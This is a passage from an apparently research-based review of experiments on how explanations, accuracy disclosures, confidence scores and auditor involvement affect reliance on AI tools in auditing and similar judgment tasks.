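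Matschak and colleagues found that perceived transparency had two opposing effects on whether participants followed wrong advice from an AI. With other beliefs held constant, participants who considered the AI more transparent were less likely to follow it into an error (a coefficient of −0.255). But they also tended to consider the AI more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people with those beliefs followed wrong advice more often (+0.428). The net effect was +0.173 for following wrong advice and +0.174 for switching to right advice. Participants who found the AI more transparent therefore followed it more, with no sign that they were better at choosing when to follow it.

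These figures describe participants' impressions of transparency, which they also rated after making their decisions. The researchers randomly assigned only the SHAP chart, and its correlation with following wrong advice was 0.105, small enough to be chance in a sample of 200. The study offers a plausible account of how explanations could mislead people, but only weak evidence that these explanations did.

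*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of harm. In the experiment, 218 people rated how well six job applicants fitted a position, from 0 to 100. An algorithm's ratings were accurate for three applicants and 40 points too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features had affected each of the algorithm's ratings.

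The researchers designed the charts to reveal the errors. One chart showed the applicant's final grade and English skills as weaknesses, although the CV on the same page listed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers had predicted that the charts would make errors more noticeable, but found no sign of this. Participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong ratings than those who didn't, while the charts made little difference when the ratings were accurate. Those who saw the charts also felt that they understood the system better. The finding about wrong ratings came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

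Written explanations have produced similar results. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Three-quarters also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not meaningfully change their accuracy. This happened even though participants learned after every case whether they had been right, which auditors rarely do.

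Lukassen and colleagues used language models in place of human readers. Here too, written explanations of SHAP values did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and they made the models worse at detecting unreliable predictions. These results may not apply to people, but they are relevant to firms considering whether to use one AI system to review another's output.

In the experiment closest to professional judgment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 proposals for a health-equity competition, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Some worked without AI, some received GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some received the recommendation with a written rationale. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analyzed 3,002 of their decisions in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Screeners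 followed the AI more often when it gave a rationale, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone.

Published accounts of the experiment differ on how these groups compared with people working alone. In the 2025 version, both AI groups did better. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), only recommendations without narratives improved decisions in the 2026 version. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the later version's explanation that "narratives suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The screeners were especially likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejection, so they turned down proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. The experiment judged correctness by the panel's view, much as auditing often judges it by the views of reviewers and inspectors.

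*Innovating with Generative AI* suggests withholding rationales when people screen ideas. An audit firm could hardly do this for significant judgments, since the audit file has to record the reasons for them. But if the tool supplies well-written reasons, an auditor under time pressure could copy them into the file, and a reviewer might mistake them for the auditor's own thinking.

### Experts who improved

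Explanations have shown the best results among people doing work they know. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked factory workers at Siemens to inspect 200 images of electronic products for defects, and 113 radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI score for each image, and some also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced it.

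| Participants | Measure | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers | Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists | Right predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists | Wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers followed more correct predictions and overruled more wrong ones. They spent about five seconds on each image with or without a heatmap.

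The radiologists' accuracy, averaged over images with and without lesions, also rose, from 79.1% to 83.8%, which Senoner and colleagues count as a success for explanations. But the radiologists overruled fewer of the wrong predictions when they had heatmaps. The gap between the shares of right and wrong predictions they accepted widened only from 30.1 to 32.9 percentage points. Most of their improvement seems to have come from following a fairly good AI more often, so the same heatmaps could do harm with a worse one.

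### What the auditor can check

Senoner and colleagues point out that many earlier experiments used laypeople or simplified tasks, so expertise might explain why their own results were better. Expertise can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists were experts too. In the health-equity experiment, written rationales affected both experts and community screeners. Hunsicker and colleagues' main results also held when they accounted for participants' recruiting experience.

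A better explanation may be that the factory workers could check the heatmap against a picture of a faultless product, so they could see almost at once whether anything was wrong with the component it highlighted. Radiologists have no picture of what a particular patient's lungs should look like. The health-equity experiment fits this pattern. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier version of that research, reports that rationales raised compliance by 12 percentage points on subjective criteria but made no significant difference on objective ones. Mouse-tracking data also showed that screeners who engaged more deeply with the AI's objective reasons for rejection overruled the AI more often, especially when it gave a rationale, which suggests that a written rationale can help people who stop to check it.

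An explanation can contain enough information to reveal an error and still not help people catch it if checking takes too much effort. Participants in Hunsicker and colleagues' study had everything they needed on one page, but they had to compare five bars with the details of a CV.

People may also avoid explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers, with an AI predicting the default risk of real $10,000 loans. Explanations could reveal that the AI penalized non-White or female borrowers, and participants who saw this were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, they undervalued explanations even when these improved their decisions. If an audit tool shows explanations only on request, auditors who face a deadline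 and already have a convenient answer may never ask for them.

None of these experiments with faulty advice involved auditors, but they suggest that explanations are most likely to help in an audit when the auditor can check them against evidence. If a tool flags a journal entry because of an unusual amount, the auditor can compare the entry with the invoice. If a SHAP chart shows that a property's value drove a loan grade, the auditor can check the appraisal date. These checks could reveal that the tool is wrong as well as confirm that it is right.

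Explanations are riskier for complex estimates. An auditor could verify every fact in the AG Insurance memo, including the number of air travelers, and still not know whether travel would end up 10% or 16% below normal. The memo could easily persuade the auditor without providing a real way to test the forecast. Yet complex estimates are where auditors have been found to discount AI, so firms have the strongest reason to add explanations there.

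Explanations also don't help auditors find errors that the tool misses. The explanations in a list of flagged journals cover only those journals, and an auditor who finds them all convincing may become less inclined to look at the rest.

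## Telling auditors how accurate the tool is

An auditor who can't test a tool's reasoning may still be able to learn how often the tool has been right. A lender doesn't need to understand a credit model to see that most of the borrowers it rated as safe repaid their loans. Auditors can use such a track record to judge how far to trust a tool in general, but not to identify which outputs are wrong, so some tools also report a confidence rating for each output.

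### What a firm can disclose

An accuracy rate is the share of past outputs that proved correct. If the tool flags entries, a firm can instead report two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of sound entries that the tool flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of misstated entries that it misses.

Estimates are almost never exactly right, so the firm has to decide how close one must be to count as accurate. In their experiment on house prices, Aghazadeh and colleagues counted a valuation as accurate if it came within $5,000 of the actual sale price. A loan-loss allowance has no sale price to compare it with, and the bank's later losses are only a rough test of its accuracy.

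The accuracy of text from a language model is even harder to express as a single rate. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lists five kinds of deficiency, including hallucinations (fabricated information) and omissions. An accuracy rate for a tool that summarizes board minutes would combine these, although they require different checks. An auditor can check a doubtful sentence against the minutes, but has to read the minutes in full to find omissions.

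A tool can also attach a confidence score to each output. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a tool that extracts values from customer statements and stores a confidence score with each one, so that auditors can set a threshold for which values to treat as exceptions.

Finally, the firm can tell auditors whether the model is static, with fixed rules and weights, or keeps learning from new data.

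Firms can tell auditors how accurate a tool is only if they have measured its accuracy. According to Board Agenda, most of the six large UK firms that the FRC reviewed had a process for certifying their automated tools. Certification could include measuring error rates on test data. But none of the six monitored how the tools affected audit quality, so they may know little about error rates on live audits.

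### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose a client has 10,000 journal entries, of which 20 are misstated, and the firm's tool catches 90% of the misstated ones. The auditor's workload then depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate.

| | 2% false-positive rate | 0.2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated entries flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Sound entries flagged | about 200 | about 20 |
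| Total flags | about 218 | about 38 |
| Share of flags that are real | 8% | 47% |
| Overall accuracy | 97.98% | 99.78% |

More than nine in ten flags from one version of the tool are false alarms, compared with about half from the other. If each flag takes half an hour to check, the auditor needs 109 hours for the first version and 19 for the second. But both versions sound excellent if the firm quotes only their overall accuracy.

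A tool that flagged nothing would classify 9,980 of the 10,000 entries correctly. Its accuracy would be 99.80%, higher than either version in the table, yet it would never find a misstatement. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when misstatements are rare, because nearly all of the score comes from entries that don't contain one.

The share of flags that are real also depends on the client:

share of flags that are real = *b* × *c* / [*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

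Here *b* is the share of entries that are misstated (the base rate), *c* is the share of misstated entries that the tool catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate. At a badly run client with 200 misstated entries instead of 20, the tool with the 2% false-positive rate would flag about 376 entries, and 48% of those flags would be real. A flag from the same tool is therefore much more likely to be real at this client. An auditor who learned to discount flags at the first client would be wrong to discount them as heavily at the second.

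Even the 8% figure can mislead, because an auditor who hears that 92% of the flags are false may skim the list. A flagged entry is still about 41 times as likely to be misstated as an entry picked at random, and the 218 flagged entries include 18 of the 20 misstatements. Whether auditors keep checking such a list may also depend on how their firm rewards the effort.

The entries the tool did not flag look very safe by comparison, since only 2 of about 9,782 are misstated. But if those two misstatements are large, they may matter more than the 18 it flagged combined. A firm can estimate how many misstatements its tool misses only by checking some of the entries it did not flag or by planting known errors in test data.

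A useful disclosure for a list of flags would therefore give the share that proved correct at similar clients and the share of known misstatements that the tool missed. The experiments on accuracy have tested much simpler statements.

### What happens when people learn the tool's record

In *Through the Looking Glass*, a doctoral dissertation on auditors' aversion to algorithms, Watson (2024) compared two remedies: telling participants how reliable an AI tool had been in the past, and explaining how it worked. Participants were more inclined to rely on the tool when they knew its record. The explanation did not significantly increase reliance, which Watson attributes to low statistical power, meaning that the study was probably too small to detect a moderate effect.

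That makes the result for the track record the firmer of the two, but it doesn't show that a track record works better than an explanation, because the test of the explanation could easily have missed an effect. Further analyses suggested that the explanation might still have some influence, through participants' confidence in the AI and their opinion of its evidence. Watson treats a rise in reliance as a success, which is right only if the tool's record is good.

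Aghazadeh and colleagues compared how a track record affects the way people respond to human and algorithmic advice. Their theory concerns managers, but their participants were 410 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant imagined owning a house and estimated its value from photographs, a description and the prices of comparable homes. They then received advice 6% below their estimate and gave a final estimate.

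The experiment varied three things, which made eight groups of 45 to 53 people. The advice came from either a real estate agent called Val Jones or an algorithm called eValEstate. Half the participants learned that 90% of the adviser's valuations were accurate. Some participants needed the value to decide whether to sell (an operating decision), while others had to report it on a business loan application (a reporting decision). The researchers expected people to feel more pressure to justify a reported figure, because a loan officer would examine it. The table gives the average weight of advice, which runs from 0 to 1.

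| Adviser | Decision | No accuracy rate | 90% accuracy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Operating | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Human | Reporting | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Algorithm | Operating | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm | Reporting | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Disclosing the accuracy rate increased the weight people gave the algorithm by 0.12 when deciding whether to sell, but not when filling in the loan application. For the human adviser, the gain was larger with the loan application. Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that people who expect scrutiny examine the rate more closely and notice that 90% means one error in ten, and that they forgive errors less readily in an algorithm than in a person.

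The table also fits another explanation. People filling in the loan application already gave the algorithm a weight of 0.72 without any accuracy rate, so that weight had less room to rise. The researchers think this explanation less likely, because the rate didn't make the algorithm seem more credible either. People relied on the algorithm about as much with the rate as without it, but with the rate they relied on the human adviser even more than on the algorithm.

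A follow-up experiment with 101 people helps explain the high starting point. For the loan application, 54% chose the algorithm as their adviser when the researchers asked for an objective estimate, but 63% chose the human when the researchers asked for an accurate one. Participants tended to see people as more prone to bias and algorithms as more prone to error. Someone who has to defend a figure to an outsider may prefer an impartial source, whatever its accuracy.

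The statistical evidence is not strong. The three-way interaction, which tests the main prediction, had a one-tailed p-value of 0.02, but within the algorithm groups alone, the difference between the two kinds of decision had a one-tailed p-value of 0.06. As the researchers intended, people felt more pressure to justify using the advice for the loan application than for the sale, but the difference was modest. Average concern was 3.82 out of 7 for the loan application and 3.44 for the sale (one-tailed p = 0.02).

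An audit resembles the loan application more than the sale, since reviewers and inspectors may question the result. Watson's finding is therefore hard to reconcile with the loan result, which might suggest that telling auditors a tool is 90% accurate would have no effect. The difference may be due to initial attitudes. Members of the public filling in a loan form already favored the algorithm, whereas auditors in the Heartland experiment discounted the AI system, so there was more for a good record to correct.

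Neither study shows that people used the accuracy record well. In the house experiment, the advice was always 6% below the participant's own first estimate. eValEstate would value the same house at $282,000 for someone who began at $300,000 and at $376,000 for someone who began at $400,000. The two valuations could not both be within $5,000 of the sale price, so the 90% rate was unrelated to the advice people received. In a pilot, participants also gave advice about the same weight whether the rate was 90% or 99%, although the second adviser would make a tenth as many errors. They may have responded to seeing a high number, regardless of its exact value.

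### Whether "learning" is a reason to trust a model

Firms with no accuracy rate to offer can still describe the kind of model they use. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, tested whether people prefer a learning algorithm to a static one. Earlier research had found that people become more reluctant to use algorithms as a task grows more uncertain. Ulla and Commerford suspected this was because people think algorithms cannot adapt.

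In their first experiment, 100 auditors with an average of seven and a half years' experience took charge of a fictional audit of an oil and gas company. The company had written down a drilling technology patent by $13.2 million because a competitor's product had made it less valuable. The audit firm's valuation system, E-Val, predicted slower growth and implied that earnings should be a further $10.5 million lower. Some auditors read that E-Val could discover new predictors and change their weights over time, while others read that its methods stayed fixed.

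The researchers varied the uncertainty with a chart of four forecasts of natural gas prices, which affect the patent's value. In one version the forecasts moved roughly together, and in the other they fluctuated and diverged. Both versions had the same average price for each year.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 145 people online who had business degrees and asked them to value the patent as if they were the company's managers. Each gave a first estimate, saw a figure from E-Val that was 20% lower, and then gave a final estimate.

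| Participants and measure | System | Lower uncertainty | Higher uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors, proposed adjustment | Learning | $5.74 million | $6.59 million |
| Auditors, proposed adjustment | Static | $6.73 million | $4.97 million |
| Business graduates, weight of advice | Learning | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Business graduates, weight of advice | Static | 0.64 | 0.63 |

When uncertainty was higher, auditors proposed adjustments that were $1.62 million larger if the system was labeled as able to learn, and business graduates gave its advice 0.12 more weight. When uncertainty was lower, the label made no significant difference in either experiment. These figures come from the 2023 version of the research. Ulla and Commerford reported the same pattern in the version published in *The Accounting Review* in 2025.

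The two experiments produced somewhat different results. Among auditors, uncertainty mainly seems to have reduced reliance on the static system, while among business graduates it increased reliance on the learning one. Ulla and Commerford suggest that the graduates were reluctant to give up estimates they had produced themselves unless the system seemed especially suited to the task. The evidence from auditors is also weaker, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.06 for their $1.62 million difference, compared with 0.02 for the graduates' difference. On average across both levels of uncertainty, auditors treated the two systems almost alike ($6.16 million and $5.85 million).

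The researchers avoided presenting the learning system as simply the better one. They told participants that the firm had built each system with leading experts, invested heavily in testing it, and approved it as a source of evidence. They gave no accuracy rate for either system, so participants had to judge for themselves how valuable the ability to learn was.

Their preference has some basis, because a model that can revise its weights may do better than one with fixed weights if gas prices stop behaving as they used to. But a model can learn only from outcomes that are already known, and the royalties from a new patent or the defaults on this year's loans won't be known until long after the auditor needs the estimate. In a sudden downturn, a learning model may have no more relevant data than a static one, and it may even adapt to a few unusual months that don't help predict the next ten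 years.

A learning system's track record can also go out of date, because the model may have changed since the firm tested it. Being told that a system learns is therefore a reason to ask for a recent test, but the graduates' answers suggest that people can easily accept the description in place of a test. Greater trust in the learning system accounted for part of its advantage under uncertainty, and one of the three statements that measured trust was about believing the system's advice without knowing for certain that it was correct.

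In another experiment, describing a tool as more sophisticated harmed auditors' judgment. According to Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*, researchers asked 84 auditors to assess the value of a client's business unit. They had planted errors and inconsistencies in the case, all pointing to a value that was too high. They told the auditors that their analytics tool was either more or less sophisticated than others on the market, and that the partner thought earlier audits had been either too skeptical or not skeptical enough. When the partner wanted less skepticism, auditors who were told the tool was more sophisticated leaned further toward the partner's preference, while those who were told the same tool was less sophisticated did not.

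Because that case had planted errors, we can tell which judgment was worse, which we can't do in the patent case. A flattering description of the tool gave auditors no new evidence about the business unit, yet it seems to have made an agreeable conclusion feel safer. The researchers advise firms to be careful about how they promote their tools. Ulla likewise says in Gies College of Business' *Study* (2025), an article about the patent research, that "how you describe features of the AI system does make a difference", though the article focuses more on building trust than on restraining it.

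### Confidence in a single output

Knowing that a tool is right 80% of the time gives an auditor no reason to doubt one output more than another. Yet another model with the same accuracy rate might disagree with the tool about the item the auditor is examining. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, starts from the fact that similarly accurate models can give the same applicant quite different scores.

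Confidence scores could fill this gap. Suppose a tool extracts 200 values from contracts and gets 160 of them right. It marks 100 values as 95% certain, and 5 of these are wrong. It marks the other 100 as 65% certain, and 35 of these are wrong. An auditor with time to check half the values would find 35 of the 40 errors by checking the less certain ones, compared with about 20 by choosing at random.

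This works only if the scores reflect how likely each output is to be wrong. If the errors were spread evenly, the auditor would find 20 in the less certain half and leave 20 in the other, while believing that only 5 were there. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, distinguishes between producing a confidence estimate and having one that is useful for predicting failure. Scores might also rank outputs well but be too high throughout, so that values marked 95% are right only 80% of the time. Auditors could still use such scores to decide what to check first, but not when to stop checking.

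*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, which is sensible if the confidence scores are sound. In another experiment, by Rechkemmer and Yin, stated confidence influenced whether people believed the AI was right, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answer. Auditors of complex estimates seldom observe a tool's accuracy, so they may rely on its stated confidence more than those participants did.

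Expressing uncertainty in words has been less useful. The same paper reports that hedged phrasing made people accept fewer of the AI's answers without making their decisions more accurate. Such vague warnings seem to lower reliance on right and wrong answers alike.

A score can also make people more confident without giving them better reason to be. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI expressed high certainty. Whether the AI was right made about half as much difference. By contrast, in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small test with experts in scheduling nurses, participants were less confident in their decisions when the screen displayed a forecast's uncertainty. Lower confidence would be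 an improvement if it led them to check more, but a confidence rating can't show whether it did.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) varied both an AI lie detector's overall accuracy and its confidence in each case. They asked 373 members of the public to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were true. The detector rated each account on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants used the same scale. For half the participants, the detector was right 89% of the time. For the other half, it was right 54% of the time, slightly better than chance.

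Participants stayed closer to the accurate detector, so they did use its overall record. But contrary to the researchers' expectations, the higher the AI's confidence that an account was a lie, the further participants moved away from its verdict.

Part of this may come from the scale. Someone who prefers moderate answers will end up far from an AI verdict of −45 even if they agree that the account is a lie. But that preference alone would have produced the same pattern for confident verdicts of "true", and the size of the deviations from those verdicts hardly changed. People seem to have been especially reluctant to endorse a confident accusation. Loconte and colleagues point to the social cost of calling someone a liar and to a general habit of assuming honesty. Auditors may feel a similar reluctance when a tool marks a manager's journal entry as probable fraud.

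The researchers compared the participants with the AI using the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true account receives a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The accurate detector scored 0.90 by itself, but people who used it scored only 0.76. People who used the poor detector scored 0.57, which was not significantly different from the detector's own score of 0.54.

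The experiment is less informative about whether people can use confidence scores to spot errors. The researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so the AI's high-confidence verdicts were no more likely to be right than its low-confidence ones, and participants lost nothing by ignoring the scores. An experiment can test whether scores help people choose which outputs to rely on only if the scores are higher for right outputs than for wrong ones.

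*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested professionals in breast imaging. Twenty radiology residents assessed 15 synthetic cases, each with an AI risk estimate that either fitted the case or conflicted with it. The estimates gave the likelihood of disease rather than the AI's confidence, but like audit risk scores, they applied to individual cases. Residents recommended the right next step in 84.0% of cases when the estimate fitted and 67.3% when it conflicted.

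The residents had less confidence in the AI's estimates when these conflicted with the case (median 2) than when they fitted it (median 4). Even so, their decisions were worse with the conflicting estimates, perhaps because an inexperienced reader can doubt an estimate without knowing the right answer. Advanced residents were hardly affected, with 90.7% right in one condition and 89.3% in the other. If the two groups were of equal size, the early-stage residents' accuracy must have fallen from about 77% to about 45%. In an audit, the junior staff who do much of the detailed testing would be in the same position as the early-stage residents.

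Firms can also use scores to decide which cases a person sees. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes an online retailer's system in which fraud analysts decide only on payments whose risk score falls in a middle band, where the model is least certain. This saves the analysts from reviewing thousands of obvious cases, but they never see a fraudulent payment that the model confidently passed. An audit firm that sorted journal entries this way would also have to check a sample of the confident results to learn how often they were wrong.

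## Giving auditors a part in building or steering the tool

Explanations and accuracy records reach auditors after someone else has built the tool. A firm could instead involve auditors earlier by letting them choose one of the tool's inputs or help develop the test. Researchers expect people to give more weight to an output they helped produce. Experiments with auditors partly support this, but none included a faulty output that auditors should have rejected.

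### How taking part could change reliance

Much of the interest in this remedy goes back to the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Accounting researchers had studied a similar idea earlier, in work on decision aids from 1998 and 2001 that Holmstrom cites in *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance* (2021). She suggests that people who help develop a tool accept it more readily because they have more control and think harder about the task.

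Taking part in building or steering a tool increases people's reliance on it through psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine". People can feel this about ideas and work as well as objects. The feeling grows when they control the thing, put effort into it, or get to know it well.

Suppose a manufacturer has set aside money for warranty repairs, and the audit firm's model predicts their cost. The auditor decides that the model should distinguish between product types. Making this decision gives the auditor some control, takes some thought, and teaches the auditor what information the model uses. The prediction starts to feel like the auditor's own work. People tend to judge what they own favorably, partly because they associate it with themselves, so the auditor gives the prediction more weight relative to the client's figure.

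Only the understanding an auditor gains from building or steering the tool helps them tell a good prediction from a bad one. An auditor who knows that the model ignores a recent product recall has a reason to doubt its prediction. The favorable feeling that comes from taking part could improve the auditor's opinion of a bad prediction as much as a good one.

*The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between giving users more influence over an AI system and having third parties control it. An audit firm that certifies its tools acts as the third party. Certification may reassure auditors, but it gives them no reason to feel that a tool is theirs.

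### Choosing an input to a warranty estimate

Holmstrom ran an experiment with senior auditors from two Big Four firms. Of the 161 auditors in the final sample, 128 were in their first year as seniors. They audited a fictional client's warranty accrual, the amount it had set aside for future repairs. All received the same prediction of warranty claims, which was materially higher than the client's figure. They then rated, on an 11-point scale, how likely the client's figure was to be materially misstated. Holmstrom took a higher rating as a sign of more reliance on the prediction.

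About half the auditors read that the prediction came from a calculation in Excel and could see how it worked. The others read that it came from a predictive model in a data analytics tool and saw only the inputs and the result. Holmstrom expected auditors to rely less on the opaque model and ownership to offset this.

She also varied who chose a key input, the product characteristics to use in the prediction. Some auditors made this choice and briefly explained it, while others read that their team had already made it. The experiment used paper rather than software, so auditors who made the choice then opened the matching sealed envelope. Every envelope contained the same dollar figure. Holmstrom dropped six auditors who had opened the wrong envelope.

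Auditors who chose the input reported more control over the prediction and a somewhat stronger sense that it was their own, but they did not rely on it more. The four groups' average ratings ranged only from 5.28 to 5.66, and neither the choice of input nor the method had a significant effect, alone or in combination.

Many of these auditors knew little about warranties and may not have understood the case well enough for the choice to mean much. Holmstrom therefore divided them by how familiar they said they were with the subject.

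| Familiarity with warranties | Method | Team chose the input | Auditor chose the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| More familiar | Visible calculation | 5.69 | 5.35 |
| More familiar | Opaque model | 4.08 | 5.38 |
| Less familiar | Visible calculation | 5.46 | 5.26 |
| Less familiar | Opaque model | 6.48 | 5.22 |

The averages for the 61 more familiar auditors fit Holmstrom's prediction. These auditors relied least on the opaque model when their team had chosen the input. When they chose the input themselves, they relied on the model about as much as on the visible calculation.

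The statistical support is thin, however. Holmstrom's planned contrast was significant (p = 0.044), but it tested whether the only 12 auditors who had the opaque model and no choice of input gave lower ratings than the other three groups combined. A firm considering this remedy would care more about whether choosing an input raised reliance on the opaque model, and that comparison had a p-value of 0.12. Holmstrom also made the split only after the full sample had shown no effect.

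Among the less familiar auditors, those who chose the input relied on the opaque model less. This decrease was almost the same size as the increase among the more familiar auditors, which helps explain why the full sample showed no effect. Holmstrom suggests that auditors who neither understood the accrual nor took part in the prediction may have accepted it blindly, and that ownership may have made them less likely to do so.

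On that reading, involvement corrects both excessive doubt and excessive trust, rather than only increasing reliance. But the case gave no correct value for the accrual, so the experiment can't show that the ratings of about 5.3 among auditors who made the choice were better than the 4.08 or 6.48 among those who didn't.

In a real audit, the choice of input would also change the prediction. That could justify relying on the prediction more, since engagement teams usually know the client's business better than the specialists who build the models. But it could also weaken the evidence, because auditors often have an incentive to confirm management's figure, and an auditor who wants to avoid an argument could choose the input that brings the prediction closest to that figure. Holmstrom excluded both possibilities from the experiment by giving everyone the same prediction.

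The effect of providing input may also depend on a personality trait called locus of control, the extent to which people believe that outcomes depend on their own actions rather than on outside forces. *Control issues* (Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2024) brought this trait into research on how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI for fair value estimates, which put a current market price on an asset or debt. If the trait matters, the same choice of inputs could affect two seniors on the same team differently.

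### Building a test or inheriting it

*Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023) examined a larger role in building a tool than choosing one input. It compared auditors who had helped to develop a set of charts with auditors who had inherited the charts from a colleague. This is the experiment described in the press release on AlphaGalileo.

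The participants were 173 audit seniors in the Netherlands with an average of four and a half years' experience. They judged whether the sales figure for a client's division looked reasonable. Five charts compared it with earlier years, budgets, industry growth, related accounts, and non-financial measures such as the number of employees. The first four comparisons supported the reported growth in sales, but the non-financial measures had fallen sharply. This mismatch is a warning sign of fraud, because a business that is really growing seldom needs far fewer people and buildings.

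Auditors in the development group wrote down what data they would use, how many years the data would cover, and where they would get it. They read about the many hours they had supposedly spent collecting and checking the data, and drew one chart themselves, which contained no warning sign. They then received the same five finished charts as everyone else.

Other auditors read that a team member named Sam had made the charts. Some of them also received a memo about the hours Sam had spent choosing, collecting and checking the data and making the charts. To give participants a reason to avoid further work, the researchers told all of them that their work on sales was about to go over budget and that the client's filing deadline was approaching.

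The researchers recorded whether auditors wanted more testing and whether they raised the warning sign by proposing to test it, asking the client's managers about it, or telling their own manager.

| Group | Wanted more testing | Raised the warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to develop the charts | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the charts | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 34% | 47% |

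Auditors who helped develop the charts were about twice as likely to want more testing as those who inherited them (one-tailed p = 0.01). They also raised the warning sign more often, but the evidence for this is weaker (one-tailed p = 0.07).

The memo had no significant effect on whether auditors wanted more testing, but it clearly increased the share who raised the warning sign, from 21% to 47%. NC State's own release (2025) quotes Brazel describing the 34% who wanted more testing with a memo as "substantially better" than the result without one, but that difference was not significant in the 2023 draft. The increase in auditors raising the warning sign is stronger evidence for the memo. The journal version, *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that a memo reduces the effect of inheriting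 a test.

Auditors who inherited the charts were not significantly less likely to notice the warning sign and were about as confident that the charts were reliable, but they responded to the warning differently. Ownership therefore seems to have affected how willing auditors were to spend effort on the warning rather than how much they believed it.

The evidence that ownership is the cause is moderate. Auditors who had helped develop the charts rated their sense of ownership at 4.74 out of 10, compared with 3.63 for those who had inherited them (p = 0.06). Statistically, this feeling accounted for part of the difference in how often the two groups wanted more testing. That difference appeared only among auditors with more experience of data visualizations. The pattern Holmstrom predicted also appeared only among more experienced auditors, though their experience was with warranties.

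The reason the memo worked is less clear. Across the whole sample, feelings of ownership did not explain the increase in follow-up. Li and colleagues found that the memo mainly helped auditors who scored high on a test of empathy, raising the share who reported the warning sign from 11% to 55%. Among less empathetic auditors, the share rose from 33% to 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that empathetic auditors identify with the colleague who did the work and come to share the feeling of ownership. But asking auditors to imagine themselves in Sam's place made no further difference.

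This mechanism has little to do with the quality of the evidence, because a colleague's long hours do not make a fraud warning more likely to be real. The memo mentioned checks on the data, which could have been a sound reason to take the charts more seriously, but it did not increase auditors' confidence in them.

Another group of auditors worked without charts, and 53% of them raised the warning sign. Auditors who inherited charts designed to bring out unusual patterns therefore did worse than auditors with only the underlying figures. The group without charts spent about 760 seconds on the data, compared with 535 for those who had helped to develop the charts, and opened the underlying figures more often. However, the 535 seconds don't include the hours it would take to develop a real test.

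A firm can't have every auditor build every test, so some auditors will inherit tests from others. Participants in the experiment said they had inherited the data analytics they used 38% of the time on average, and firms are increasingly centralizing development. A memo takes little effort to write and remains useful after its author leaves the team. But the test in the experiment came from Sam, a colleague on the same team, and auditors might react differently to one from a central office they have never dealt with.

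Even when a senior builds a test, the manager who reviews it usually had no part in building it. *Can Prior Consultations with Specialists Backfire on Auditors?* (Brazel et al., 2026) found that managers thought seniors who had previously worked with analytics specialists were more competent, but relied less on the analytics those seniors later produced alone. A senior's confidence in a test they built may therefore not carry over to the manager.

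### Attachment to one's own forecast

Ownership of a forecast can also make people rely less on a tool. In many studies of algorithm aversion, participants make a forecast before they see the algorithm's, and the effort can leave them attached to their own. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, argue that researchers have often mistaken this attachment for a dislike of algorithms.

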